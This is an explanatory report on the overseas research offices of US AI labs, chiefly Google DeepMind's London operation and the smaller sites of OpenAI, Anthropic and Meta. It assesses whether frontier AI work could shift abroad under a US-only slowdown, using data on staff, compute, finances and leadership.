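# Overseas research offices of US AI labs and a US-only slowdown

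## What are these offices, and what would moving work to them mean?

The largest US artificial intelligence companies employ researchers outside the United States. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, where Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010. He sold it to Google four years later, according to Reuters' *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025). OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Meta (the owner of Facebook) between them employ researchers in London, Zurich, Paris, Tokyo and other cities. In this report, an overseas office is a site outside the United States run by a US firm or a subsidiary it owns, and it counts only to the extent that its staff do research. Many of them do other work. OpenAI's London staff, about 200 people in April 2026, included customer support, policy and sales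 teams, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

These offices would matter in a US-only slowdown, in which a law, an order or an agreement limited frontier work (the research, training and testing that produce the most capable models of the day) in the United States or by US firms, and no other country adopted a matching limit. A firm with a laboratory in London would not have to set up a new office to continue this work abroad, because it would already have a building, a payroll and experienced researchers there.

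### What frontier work needs

AI research first needs researchers, who decide what to try, write the code and interpret the results. Most of what they try also needs compute, meaning chips and time on them.

The heaviest use of compute is the training run, the continuous computation that produces a model. A model consists of numbers called weights, each setting the strength of one connection in a large network. During training, chips repeatedly pass examples through the network, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a paper by Google's engineers, reports that the company trained that model on several groups of 8,960 chips each, spread over more than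 one data centre, and that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour.

An office with a tenth of the chips can't simply train a model for ten times as long, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, according to the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of that size every month.

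Big training runs nevertheless account for a small part of research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only about a tenth went on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. The OpenAI figures cover one frontier firm in one year and measure spending rather than calculations performed, but the gap is wide enough that the broad point probably holds. Much of the work that advances the frontier is done in pieces far smaller than a flagship run, and a few researchers with a login can manage one from anywhere.

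The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training run. Unpublished know-how, such as which ideas worked, which failed at scale and what settings to use, is harder to pin down. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost, since most of the money was spent finding that out. Colleagues in an overseas office are better placed to do this than any competitor, to the extent that the firm already shares its code and results with them.

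Frontier work also needs data, including immense collections of text and images for the first stage and more specialised material for later stages, some of which takes a lot of human labour to produce. It also needs money. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent roughly $4.1 billion of its $9.7 billion total for 2025 on research compute. The sums have grown since. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-sale filing. No research office raises money on that scale, and each relies on what its parent company sends.

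### Where the staff sit and where the chips sit

A researcher in London can use a data centre in the United States. She writes code on a laptop, sends the job over the network to a cluster, perhaps in Iowa or Georgia, and reads the results as they come back. The chips running the job must exchange data with one another very quickly, but the researcher's connection to the cluster can be slow. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), considers a round-trip delay of more than 100 milliseconds acceptable for AI training in general, and concludes that users in Britain can rely on computers overseas for it.

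DeepMind was based in London but trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, at Google's data centre in the US state of Georgia. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on the model, reports that the training took 920 hours in November and December 2020. The paper gives the location of the chips but not of each person who worked on the run.

Offices and data centres can also move in opposite directions. RTÉ reported that OpenAI took its first permanent London office in April 2026, with room for 544 people, about a week after pausing its main data centre project in Britain. At a UK Parliament committee hearing, one speaker questioned whether Britain gained anything by training models at home when firms could train wherever capacity was available and cheap. The speaker mentioned a planned site in the north of England that could not switch on before 2033.

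US officials also treat the user's location and the machine's location as separate matters. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), issued a rule in November 2026 because customers could increasingly use advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. The rule requires licences for data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It was not written with a US firm's London researchers in mind, but they too can use computers in another country.

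Staff and chips can each be in the United States or abroad, which gives four combinations.

| | Chips in the United States | Chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff in the United States** | Work on US soil. Nothing has moved. | The computation has moved and the research has not. This does not count as moving work to an overseas office. |
| **Staff abroad** | Counts as moving work, but the firm still depends on machines on US soil. | Counts as moving work in full. Neither the people nor the machines are on US soil. |

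Moving work means shifting it from the top row to the bottom one. Research that London staff were already doing before a slowdown began has not moved, although it might well continue. The top right-hand combination could get round a badly drafted limit, such as one that applied only to data centres on US soil, but it doesn't require an overseas research office.

The bottom right-hand combination is often less independent of Washington than it looks, because chips abroad may still have an American owner. Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues found that foreign cloud companies own and operate the overwhelming share of the computing infrastructure in Britain. He said the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

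### Three kinds of move

Firms can "leave" in ways that differ greatly in speed and difficulty, and discussions often conflate them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through the companies that rent out compute, distinguishes developers that relocate their businesses from those that move only their workloads. For overseas offices, it helps to divide these moves further by what the firm has to move.

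The smallest step a firm could take is to assign more work to people it already employs abroad. If a manager in California hands a project to a team in London, that team already has its accounts, code access and working relationships, so nobody needs a visa and no chips have to cross a border. The change could take effect within days. OpenAI has done something similar for ordinary business reasons. In February 2026 it announced that its London researchers would "own key components" of its frontier model development, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that London staff were already playing a key role in products such as the coding tool Codex and the model GPT-5.2, as ITPro's *'A huge vote of confidence'* reported.

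OpenAI announced that change because it wanted people to know. A firm that reassigned work to get round a limit would have no such reason, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models, and even less about systems that companies use only internally. A change in who leads a project shows up almost only in internal records. Reassignment is still limited, because the existing staff can take on only so much work and, if they use US clusters, the firm's most valuable equipment remains where US officials can reach it.

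Transferring staff and weights to an overseas office goes further. Researchers have to agree to move, find housing and get permission to work. Copying the weights to a foreign server may take only hours, but the copy is of little use without many chips nearby. The transfer may also need a licence under export controls, which require government permission to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. A large move of personnel would involve hundreds if not thousands of people and attract heavy press coverage, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

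The most drastic step is to move the company's legal home, the country whose law creates the parent company. Research sites and legal homes often differ. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its main offices in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the British government's memorandum with it on AI opportunities and security is between DSIT and Google LLC of California. Changing the legal home would not by itself move any researchers or chips. A firm would attempt it to escape US authority over the whole company, and Redwood Research argues in an essay that this would require moving its chips, employees, money and intellectual property too. Redwood concludes that the president could easily stop such a move by using existing powers to block chip exports and freeze transactions.

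That argument seems strong against a change of legal home. Redwood Research extends it to departures in which a firm gradually moves its employees and data centres abroad, and expects a substantial backlash there too. The argument is much weaker against reassignment. A firm that gives London a bigger share of its projects has not left the United States, and there may be no single event to provoke a reaction. But the essay also notes that a firm relying on US cloud providers remains exposed to US enforcement, and reassignment alone doesn't change that.

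### Why it would matter

Economists call it leakage when a local rule pushes activity elsewhere instead of ending it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to taxes on data centres and argues that, without coordination between jurisdictions, mobile firms may change where they train and run their models. A slowdown could put more pressure on firms to move work than a tax would, because a firm can pay a tax and carry on at home, but a binding limit would not give it that option.

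To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leading firm does 100 units of frontier work a month, 80 in the United States and 20 abroad, and a US-only slowdown halves the American part. The firm's total falls by only 40%, from 100 to 60, because the overseas work continues. If the overseas offices then take up 10 of the 40 lost units, the total is 70 and the drop is 30%. In general, the drop is the US share of the work, times the size of the cut, times the fraction of the lost work that the overseas offices do not take up. Here that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3.

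A project that would have taken 12 months takes 24 at half speed, 20 if the overseas work merely continues, and about 17 if some of the lost work also moves overseas. In the last case, a rule that delays work on US soil by a year delays this firm's next model by about five months. If the firm leads the world, the global frontier is delayed by at most that much, and by less if a rival elsewhere is close behind.

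The sum wrongly treats all frontier work as interchangeable. If the limit stopped one flagship training run and no overseas office could perform it, a hundred extra experiments in Zurich would not produce the model. But the firm could use what it learned from them as soon as the limit ended, so it might make up part of the delay. Work abroad might also be less productive because of a shortage of chips or colleagues, in which case it would make up less of the delay.

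Companies do raise the prospect of moving elsewhere. In a submission to a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI wrote that companies make strategic decisions about where to train models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this passage while criticising the wider claim that regulation drives AI firms away. Redwood Research observes that AI companies have tried to use the possibility of relocation to bargain against regulation. Such statements are weak evidence of what a firm would do, because a firm with no intention of moving can still benefit from making them.

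For overseas offices to carry on frontier work during a US-only slowdown, three conditions would have to hold together:

- **The law leaves the office free.** A limit on training inside US territory might not apply to a London team using foreign chips, while a limit on US companies and everything they own might.
- **The office has the means.** It needs enough skilled staff, the weights and know-how to build on, money from the parent, and compute that Washington cannot switch off. A team abroad that depends on US clusters could be legally free to work and still have nothing to work with.
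- **The host country allows it.** The government in London, Paris, Bern or Tokyo might welcome the extra research, or it might adopt a limit of its own.

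## How much of Google's frontier AI work is done in London?

Google DeepMind is the only one of these labs with its headquarters outside the United States. If any overseas office could continue frontier work during a US-only slowdown, it is probably the one in London. Roughly a fifth to a third of Google DeepMind's staff seem to work there. But the executive in charge of Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, works in California, and the London staff rely on Google for chips and money.

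### Who owns DeepMind, and who decides

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million, according to Cyprus Mail. DeepMind's managers later tried to win back some independence, proposing options that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in April 2021. The managers could not change DeepMind's structure without Alphabet's approval. DeepMind got an ethics board to review its work, and Google executives held most of the seats.

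In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI laboratory that Jeff Dean had co-founded at Google in 2011. The merger left Hassabis in charge of a much larger organisation. According to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, he demanded and won more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator in 2024, which shifted power towards London. In August 2026 Google reassigned much of the authority it had given him.

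A recent dispute over military work also tested who decides. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. In May a group of London staff sought recognition for a union. Google refused to recognize it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who had lobbied inside the company for months without success.

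The London staff have their own views and some leverage, since they can quit, but they don't have a veto. In a slowdown, Google's management would decide whether London carried on. A London team that wanted to continue against Google's wishes would probably do no better than the managers did in 2021.

DeepMind's legal structure gives it little room to act alone. The British company behind the laboratory, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is a foreign subsidiary, which means it is legally separate from its American parent but controlled by it. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, it earned all its turnover that year, £1.33 billion, by selling research and development to other Alphabet companies. Other Alphabet companies also employ all its staff, and charged it £1.01 billion for them in 2024. Google LLC, the American company between it and Alphabet, promised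 in writing to support it financially for at least 12 months from the accounts' approval in July 2025. Its two directors, neither of whom is Hassabis, live in Ireland and the United States, according to the company-data site CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*.

The company made a profit of £174 million in 2024, but it doesn't hold a large cash reserve. Other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million, two-thirds of its £687 million in assets, partly because it pays spare cash into a pool that the whole group shares.

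It also doesn't seem to pay for much compute. Its running costs in 2024, excluding staff, were only about £102 million, whereas Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research compute that year at about $5 billion. Its computer equipment had a book value of zero. Its reported energy use, including heating, averaged about 840 kilowatts. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips. Divided among the chips in just one group, 840 kilowatts would be 94 watts each, and a modern AI chip draws several hundred. Some other part of Alphabet must pay for training Gemini.

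These accounts are a better guide to legal ownership than to who does the research. The directors report that the 2023 merger, which reorganised all of Google's AI research, "had no impact on the operations of the company." The research organisation is evidently different from the legal company, and a slowdown law would have to deal with both.

### How many people work in London?

The accounts give no headcount because the company has no employees. A common but rough estimate is about 2,000 people in Britain out of roughly 6,000 worldwide. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts the British number between 1,000 and 2,000. Figures from the union drive are near the lower end. Fortune (2026) reported that recognition would cover around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, and the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* gives a figure of more than 1,000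 workers there. Either number could leave people out, because Google and the union disagree about which staff the union would represent.

The staff bill provides a rough check on the headcount. £1.01 billion is about £1 million each for 1,000 people, or about £500,000 each for 2,000. Both averages are very high, but the second is easier to believe, even though rival firms are trying to poach researchers. This assumes that the bill covers the London staff and few others, which is not clear from the accounts.

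Google UK's headcount is less useful. The union sent its request to Google UK, so that company presumably employs many of the researchers. But it had 7,029 staff in 2024, according to company accounts reported by City AM, which is far too many to be DeepMind alone.

The worldwide total is also uncertain. The Information counted about 5,600 DeepMind employees in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier, partly because Google moved existing teams into DeepMind, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates only 4,013 in March 2026. London has between 18% and 36% of the staff based on The Information's total, and could have as much as half based on Revelio's, though an outside estimate that low may well miss some of the teams that joined recently.

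A third of the staff may do less than a third of the frontier work, because DeepMind also works on weather forecasting, genetics, new materials and nuclear fusion. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) reported that DeepMind planned to open an automated laboratory for materials research in Britain in 2026, under an agreement with the British government. In a slowdown, Google could move some of these scientists to frontier work, as it has done before. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its paper on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within about a year, some of them to Gemini projects.

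### Who runs Gemini, and from where?

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would give up the daily management of DeepMind. His new titles are Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, according to the messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and he wrote that he would advise DeepMind's leaders from its new London offices.

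DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, became senior vice-president in charge of the lab and reports to Pichai. Google did not appoint another chief executive of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer products. He has spent 13 years at DeepMind, much of that time in London. When Pichai earlier made him Google's chief AI architect, Reuters reported that he would move to California. According to The Next Web, oversight of Gemini moved with him.

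Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left Google with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a company called Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini's development with Noam Shazeer, who had gone to OpenAI in June. These departures left Kavukcuoglu as Gemini's only joint leader still at Google.

Some observers regard this as an orderly handover. Peers thought the news didn't mean much, writing in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Hassabis "wasn't the one running DeepMind on a day-to-day basis." On the day of the announcement, Nolan (2026) described the change as formalising a shift that was already under way. Hassabis's message to staff fits this account, since he wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while."

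Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that the loss of a chief executive would bring DeepMind further inside the parent company. Workers described a "background pressure" of things moving to California, and one engineer said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving, and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Three engineers are a small sample of several thousand employees, and Google has an interest in reassuring its London staff.

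The two accounts differ mainly over motive, which matters little here. If Peers is right, Hassabis had stopped running Gemini day to day before August, and the announcement only confirmed it. If anything, that further weakens the case that Gemini is run from London, because the change is older and more settled. If the engineers are right, the reorganisation was one more step in a process that hasn't finished. In both cases, the person who directs Gemini now works in the US, where a limit on frontier work would apply most directly. Google's rebuttal does support the claim that London still has senior people, which affects how quickly the office could take over.

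To measure London's share of the work, it is better to look at where each stage of building a model is done than at where the managers are based. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, and post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Coding ability and safety each need specialised work. Google's announcement groups all of this under Gemini model development and doesn't divide it by city. A London team could lead one of these stages while reporting to a manager in California, so the reorganisation doesn't prove that London has become a branch office.

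### Could London run a frontier programme alone?

The reasons to think it could are its people and experience, which a new office could not build up in a few months. Before the merger, DeepMind was a complete research organisation and trained the language model Gopher. Much of its leadership is still in London, along with at least 1,000 staff. It also does safety research there with the government's AI Security Institute, including work on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

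The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because DeepMind trained Gopher on Google's chips in Georgia, and the independent laboratory of 2020 is now part of an organisation that spans Britain and the US. Nobody has tried to separate the London part again. On its own, it would presumably have gaps in the kinds of work Google has concentrated in California.

Nolan also reports that DeepMind's share of hiring has fallen, citing Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind made 49% of the hires recorded at these companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26, as rivals expanded in London and elsewhere. Worldwide, about two people now join DeepMind's research and engineering staff for each one who leaves, compared with twelve in the spring of 2023.

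Zeki also found what Nolan calls a net loss of expertise in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound, because these specialists made up 19.2% of the leavers and only 15.6% of the joiners. Their share fell, but their number probably did not, since with two joiners for each leaver, about 31 such specialists would arrive for every 19 who left. But averages are a poor guide to losses among the most experienced people, several of whom have left. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left London for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed him.

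The case against is mostly that London depends on the rest of Google, starting with chips. Google designs its own, and its *Featured authors* page lists a separate executive, Amin Vahdat, as Chief Technologist for AI and Infrastructure. DeepMind therefore depends on engineers outside its organisation for the machines it trains on, wherever those machines are. It doesn't control its share of them either. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said that Google usually responds to a failing project with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities." London researchers who fell out with headquarters could lose their chips without any change in the law.

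Money is nearly as hard to replace. The sale to Google gave DeepMind "a parent company that prints cash," according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (March 2026). By August, Google expected to spend up to $205 billion on capital investments that year, and its free cash flow (the cash left after such investments) had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004, according to The Next Web. Not all of that spending is for AI research, and an independent London laboratory would need less, but it would still need many times what British start-ups raise. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its first funding round raised $1.1 billion, which is remarkable for a new company but only about half of one per cent of Google's planned investment for the year.

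Even people who leave Google on good terms still rely on its computers. Discovery Loop's founders include some of the most respected engineers in the industry and could presumably have chosen almost any backer, but Google is a founding investor in their company and supplies its computing capacity.

Data would also be a problem, though a less visible one. More than 950 million people a month use the Gemini app, and Google has built the model into its search engine. London staff learn what this use shows about where Gemini fails only because Google shares it with them. They can presumably work with Gemini's code and weights every day, but only as employees of Alphabet companies using Alphabet's systems. If Google cut the office off, its researchers would have only what they remembered and what DeepMind had published. DeepMind has published less since 2025, when the Financial Times reported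 that it had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers.

So London could not run a frontier programme without Google, but a US-only slowdown wouldn't necessarily require it to. If the limit stopped work in the United States but left Google free to support its British staff, Google could keep providing money and access to any chips the limit did not cover. London would still lose the help of its American colleagues, and either someone there would have to take over the direction of Gemini from Kavukcuoglu or he would have to move back. Google has already moved that job across the Atlantic once, and Hassabis, who ran the whole laboratory until August 2026, still works in the London office.

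## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do in their offices abroad?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all direct their model development from California and have nothing abroad on the scale of Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Most of the foreign offices that OpenAI and Anthropic have opened since 2023 sell to local businesses, help customers use the products and deal with governments. Only a few do research. On the latest figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 110 known researchers in London and Zurich, while Google DeepMind has at least 1,000 staff of all kinds in London alone.

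| Firm | City | Year opened | Staff | Researchers | Kind of research | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | London | 2023 | About 200 (April 2026) | About 30 (February 2026) | Data, evaluation, alignment, reliability; work on Codex and GPT-5.2 | 544 people, from 2027 |
| OpenAI | Zurich | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown since its founders left in 2025 | At first, models combining images and text; now unknown | Unknown |
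| OpenAI | Paris | Announced 2024 | Unknown | None known | Mainly commercial and policy work | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Tokyo | 2024 | Unknown | None known | Mainly commercial | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Dublin | 2023 | Over 120 in Ireland (October 2026) | None known | Sales, support and customer engineering | 450 planned hires |
| OpenAI | Singapore | 2026 (applied AI lab) | Unknown | None known | Customer engineering | About 200 people |
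| Anthropic | London | 2023 | Over 200 (April 2026) | About 60 (April 2026) | Safety | 800 people |
| Anthropic | Zurich | 2025 | Unknown | About 20 (November 2026) | Developing and improving Claude | About 150 desks, from 2027 (reported) |
| Anthropic | Tokyo | 2025 | Unknown | None known | Mainly commercial | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Paris, Munich | Announced 2025 | Unknown | None known | Commercial, policy and partnership work | Unknown |
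| Anthropic | Singapore | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; has a safety agreement with the government | Unknown |
| Meta | Paris | 2015 | Unknown | Unknown | Computer vision, language, brain signals | Unknown |
| Meta | London | About 2018 (AI research) | Unknown | Unknown | Language and other AI research | Unknown |
| Meta | Zurich | 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Virtual reality; models combining images and text | New offices, size unknown |

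### OpenAI

London was OpenAI's first office outside the United States. The company announced it as an extension of its research and development, and also planned sales teams there (OpenAI, 2023). Tech.eu reported that the office had around 30 researchers in February 2026. Two months later it had about 200 staff in total, so researchers made up about 15% of the office if their number had changed little.

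OpenAI promised that London would "own key components" of frontier development, which it listed as "data, evaluation, alignment and reliability work." London researchers would therefore be responsible for some of the work of choosing what a model learns from, measuring what it can do, making it behave as its developers intend and making it fail less often. The choice of data strongly affects how capable a model becomes. But OpenAI did not list the design of the network, the first stage of training or the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. An office that also owned those would be much closer to building a model by itself.

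Mark Chen, the research chief, had also credited London with a part in Codex and GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that the office contributes to released products, but it is poor evidence of how much, because Chen was announcing an investment that British ministers were about to praise and gave no measure of London's share. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026). London's 30 researchers were less than one per cent of the March total. Their share of OpenAI's research staff must be higher, since the total includes other employees, but it is still likely to be small.

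OpenAI's British subsidiary employed 110 people on average in 2025, according to its accounts, as reported by Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. It spent £117.8 million on research and development, which it charged to its parent, up from £48.2 million in 2024. Its total administrative expenses rose from £64.6 million to £264.1 million. If those expenses include the research costs, research fell from about three-quarters of the total to about 45% in a year, while all other expenses grew roughly ninefold. The London office seems to have started mainly with research and then added salespeople faster than researchers.

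The same accounts allow a rough check on the number of researchers. At the average cost of £2.3 million per employee, £117.8 million would pay for about 50 people. Researchers probably cost more than average, and some engineers would count as research staff, so this is roughly consistent with the figure of about 30 researchers. Spending is a weaker guide to the amount of work done, because share awards made up £168 million of the £258 million staff bill and their value depends on what investors think OpenAI is worth.

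OpenAI declined to give a hiring target or an investment figure when it announced its London research hub, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Chen said that OpenAI had hired from Google DeepMind before and would offer pay "very competitive with what Google DeepMind is offering." London is one of the few cities where a firm could hire a team with frontier experience locally, so OpenAI could probably hire faster there than in most places, though it would have to pay a lot.

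OpenAI's Zurich office shows how easily a small office can lose the people it was built around. In December 2024 OpenAI hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind to open the office. The three had worked together for years on systems that process images and text. In June 2025 they all left for Meta. It is unclear how much research OpenAI still does in Zurich, but the team there is presumably small, since the company has chosen London as its main research site abroad.

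OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024 and chose Tadao Nagasaki, who had run Amazon's cloud business in Japan, to lead it. It also released a version of GPT-4 adapted to Japanese, but adapting a finished model for a market doesn't advance the frontier. The Paris office, which OpenAI announced later that year, also seems to deal mainly with businesses and government. Individual researchers may work from either city, but OpenAI has not presented either office as a research centre.

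OpenAI calls its newest sites "applied AI labs", which is misleading. It opened one in Singapore in May 2026 and announced another in October in Dublin, where it has its European headquarters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, describes the Dublin lab as a deployment unit in which engineers help customers build on existing models. The new jobs are for engineers who work with customers or on privacy, and for sales and support staff. OpenAI employs more than 120 people in Ireland and plans to hire 450, which it could do without adding anyone to frontier work.

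### Anthropic

Anthropic's London office had more than 200 staff in April 2026, including about 60 safety researchers. That is twice as many researchers as OpenAI had reported in London two months earlier, and they made up a larger share of their office than OpenAI's researchers did. Safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally and training them to behave well, but it doesn't normally include the main training run.

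Safety research can also improve products, however. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when comparing its responses, began largely as safety research. It then helped to make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass audience. A London team that tries to make Claude more honest or easier to control may also make it a better product. A US-only slowdown might well exempt safety research, and the firm and the regulator would then have to agree on which work qualifies.

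The London office is also a sales base. Pip White, a sales executive responsible for northern Europe and Israel, described London as one of Anthropic's "most important research and commercial hubs outside the US" in CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). In September 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 new jobs in London and Dublin as part of an expansion it attributed almost entirely to demand from business customers. It described only Zurich as "research-focused".

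Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The April figure for London would be about 4% of that, and the true share may be somewhat higher because London has probably grown since. TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人* reported in July that Anthropic planned to double its staff in New York, its largest office outside San Francisco, to 1,000 within the year, which is more than the 800 a full London office would have.

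Anthropic's Zurich office has fewer people but works more directly on the model. It opened in early 2025 under Neil Houlsby, a researcher who came from Google DeepMind. He has said that the team works on developing and improving Claude, according to Ticinonews' *Anthropic investe a Zurigo?* (2026). Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026) reported that about 20 people on LinkedIn say they do AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and that about half of them joined in the six months before November 2026. The real number could be higher, since not everyone has a LinkedIn profile, but probably not several times higher.

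Anthropic may be planning a much bigger office in Zurich. The newspaper Tages-Anzeiger, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had leased about 2,500 square metres in a former post office, enough for about 150 desks. The report is plausible because the property firm Colliers had separately announced a lease of that size in the building to an international technology company that it didn't name. Anthropic declined to comment. Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025) noted in a later update that it is not known how many people the company wants to employ there.

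Anthropic's other foreign offices are largely commercial. When it opened its Tokyo office, the company put the head of its Japanese business in the leadership group for worldwide sales. Anthropic (2025) described Paris and Munich as hubs for "commercial growth, policy collaboration, and partnership development." The same announcement promised a European workforce ranging from research to sales, but this covered Europe as a whole, so staff in London and Zurich alone would fulfill the promise. It also mentioned offices in Dublin, Seoul and Bengaluru, none of which Anthropic has singled out for research.

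It is less clear whether Anthropic's Singapore office is a research site. When the company opened the office in October 2026, it also signed an agreement with Singapore's government on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). It gave no headcount. The agreement alone doesn't make the office a research site, because Anthropic could carry it out with a few local staff and researchers in San Francisco.

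### Meta

Meta did almost the reverse. It began with a serious research lab abroad, which once built a model close to the frontier, and has since concentrated that work in California.

Facebook (now Meta) opened a Paris branch of its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in June 2015, six months before OpenAI existed. AI pioneer Yann LeCun had founded FAIR in 2013. Researchers in Paris published widely and trained doctoral students jointly with French universities. In February 2023 a team of 14, mostly in Paris, released the first Llama language model. They trained the largest version, with 65 billion weights, on 2,048 chips in about three weeks, and it matched some of the best models other laboratories had described publicly.

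Llama is the best evidence that a US firm's overseas office can lead the development of a major model. Meta supplied the chips and the money, but the Paris researchers made many of the technical decisions. An office can also lose that ability quickly. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the original team of 14, left within months to help found the French AI company Mistral. By May 2025 only three of the team still worked at Meta, which had given responsibility for later Llama models to a much larger product group.

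Meta reorganised again in June 2025, after investing about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed FAIR. A small team in California, TBD Lab, took over the most advanced models. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the division's product and infrastructure teams, but none from TBD Lab. It is unclear how many of the lost jobs were in Paris or London, but the decision to spare TBD Lab suggests that Meta expected its next frontier model to come from the California team.

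LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta, and set up a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence, headquartered in Paris. He had worked mainly in New York, doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence and was pursuing a different approach. With his departure, Paris lost a powerful supporter inside Meta, though his new company gave researchers there another place to work. His leaving did little harm to Meta's ability to train language models, much less than the earlier loss of the Llama team.

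Meta still does research in Paris. In recent years, researchers there have worked on computer vision, including models that learn from images without human labels, and on decoding brain activity. A frontier firm can use some of this, since its models have to interpret pictures and video, but a vision team isn't a programme for building a general model.

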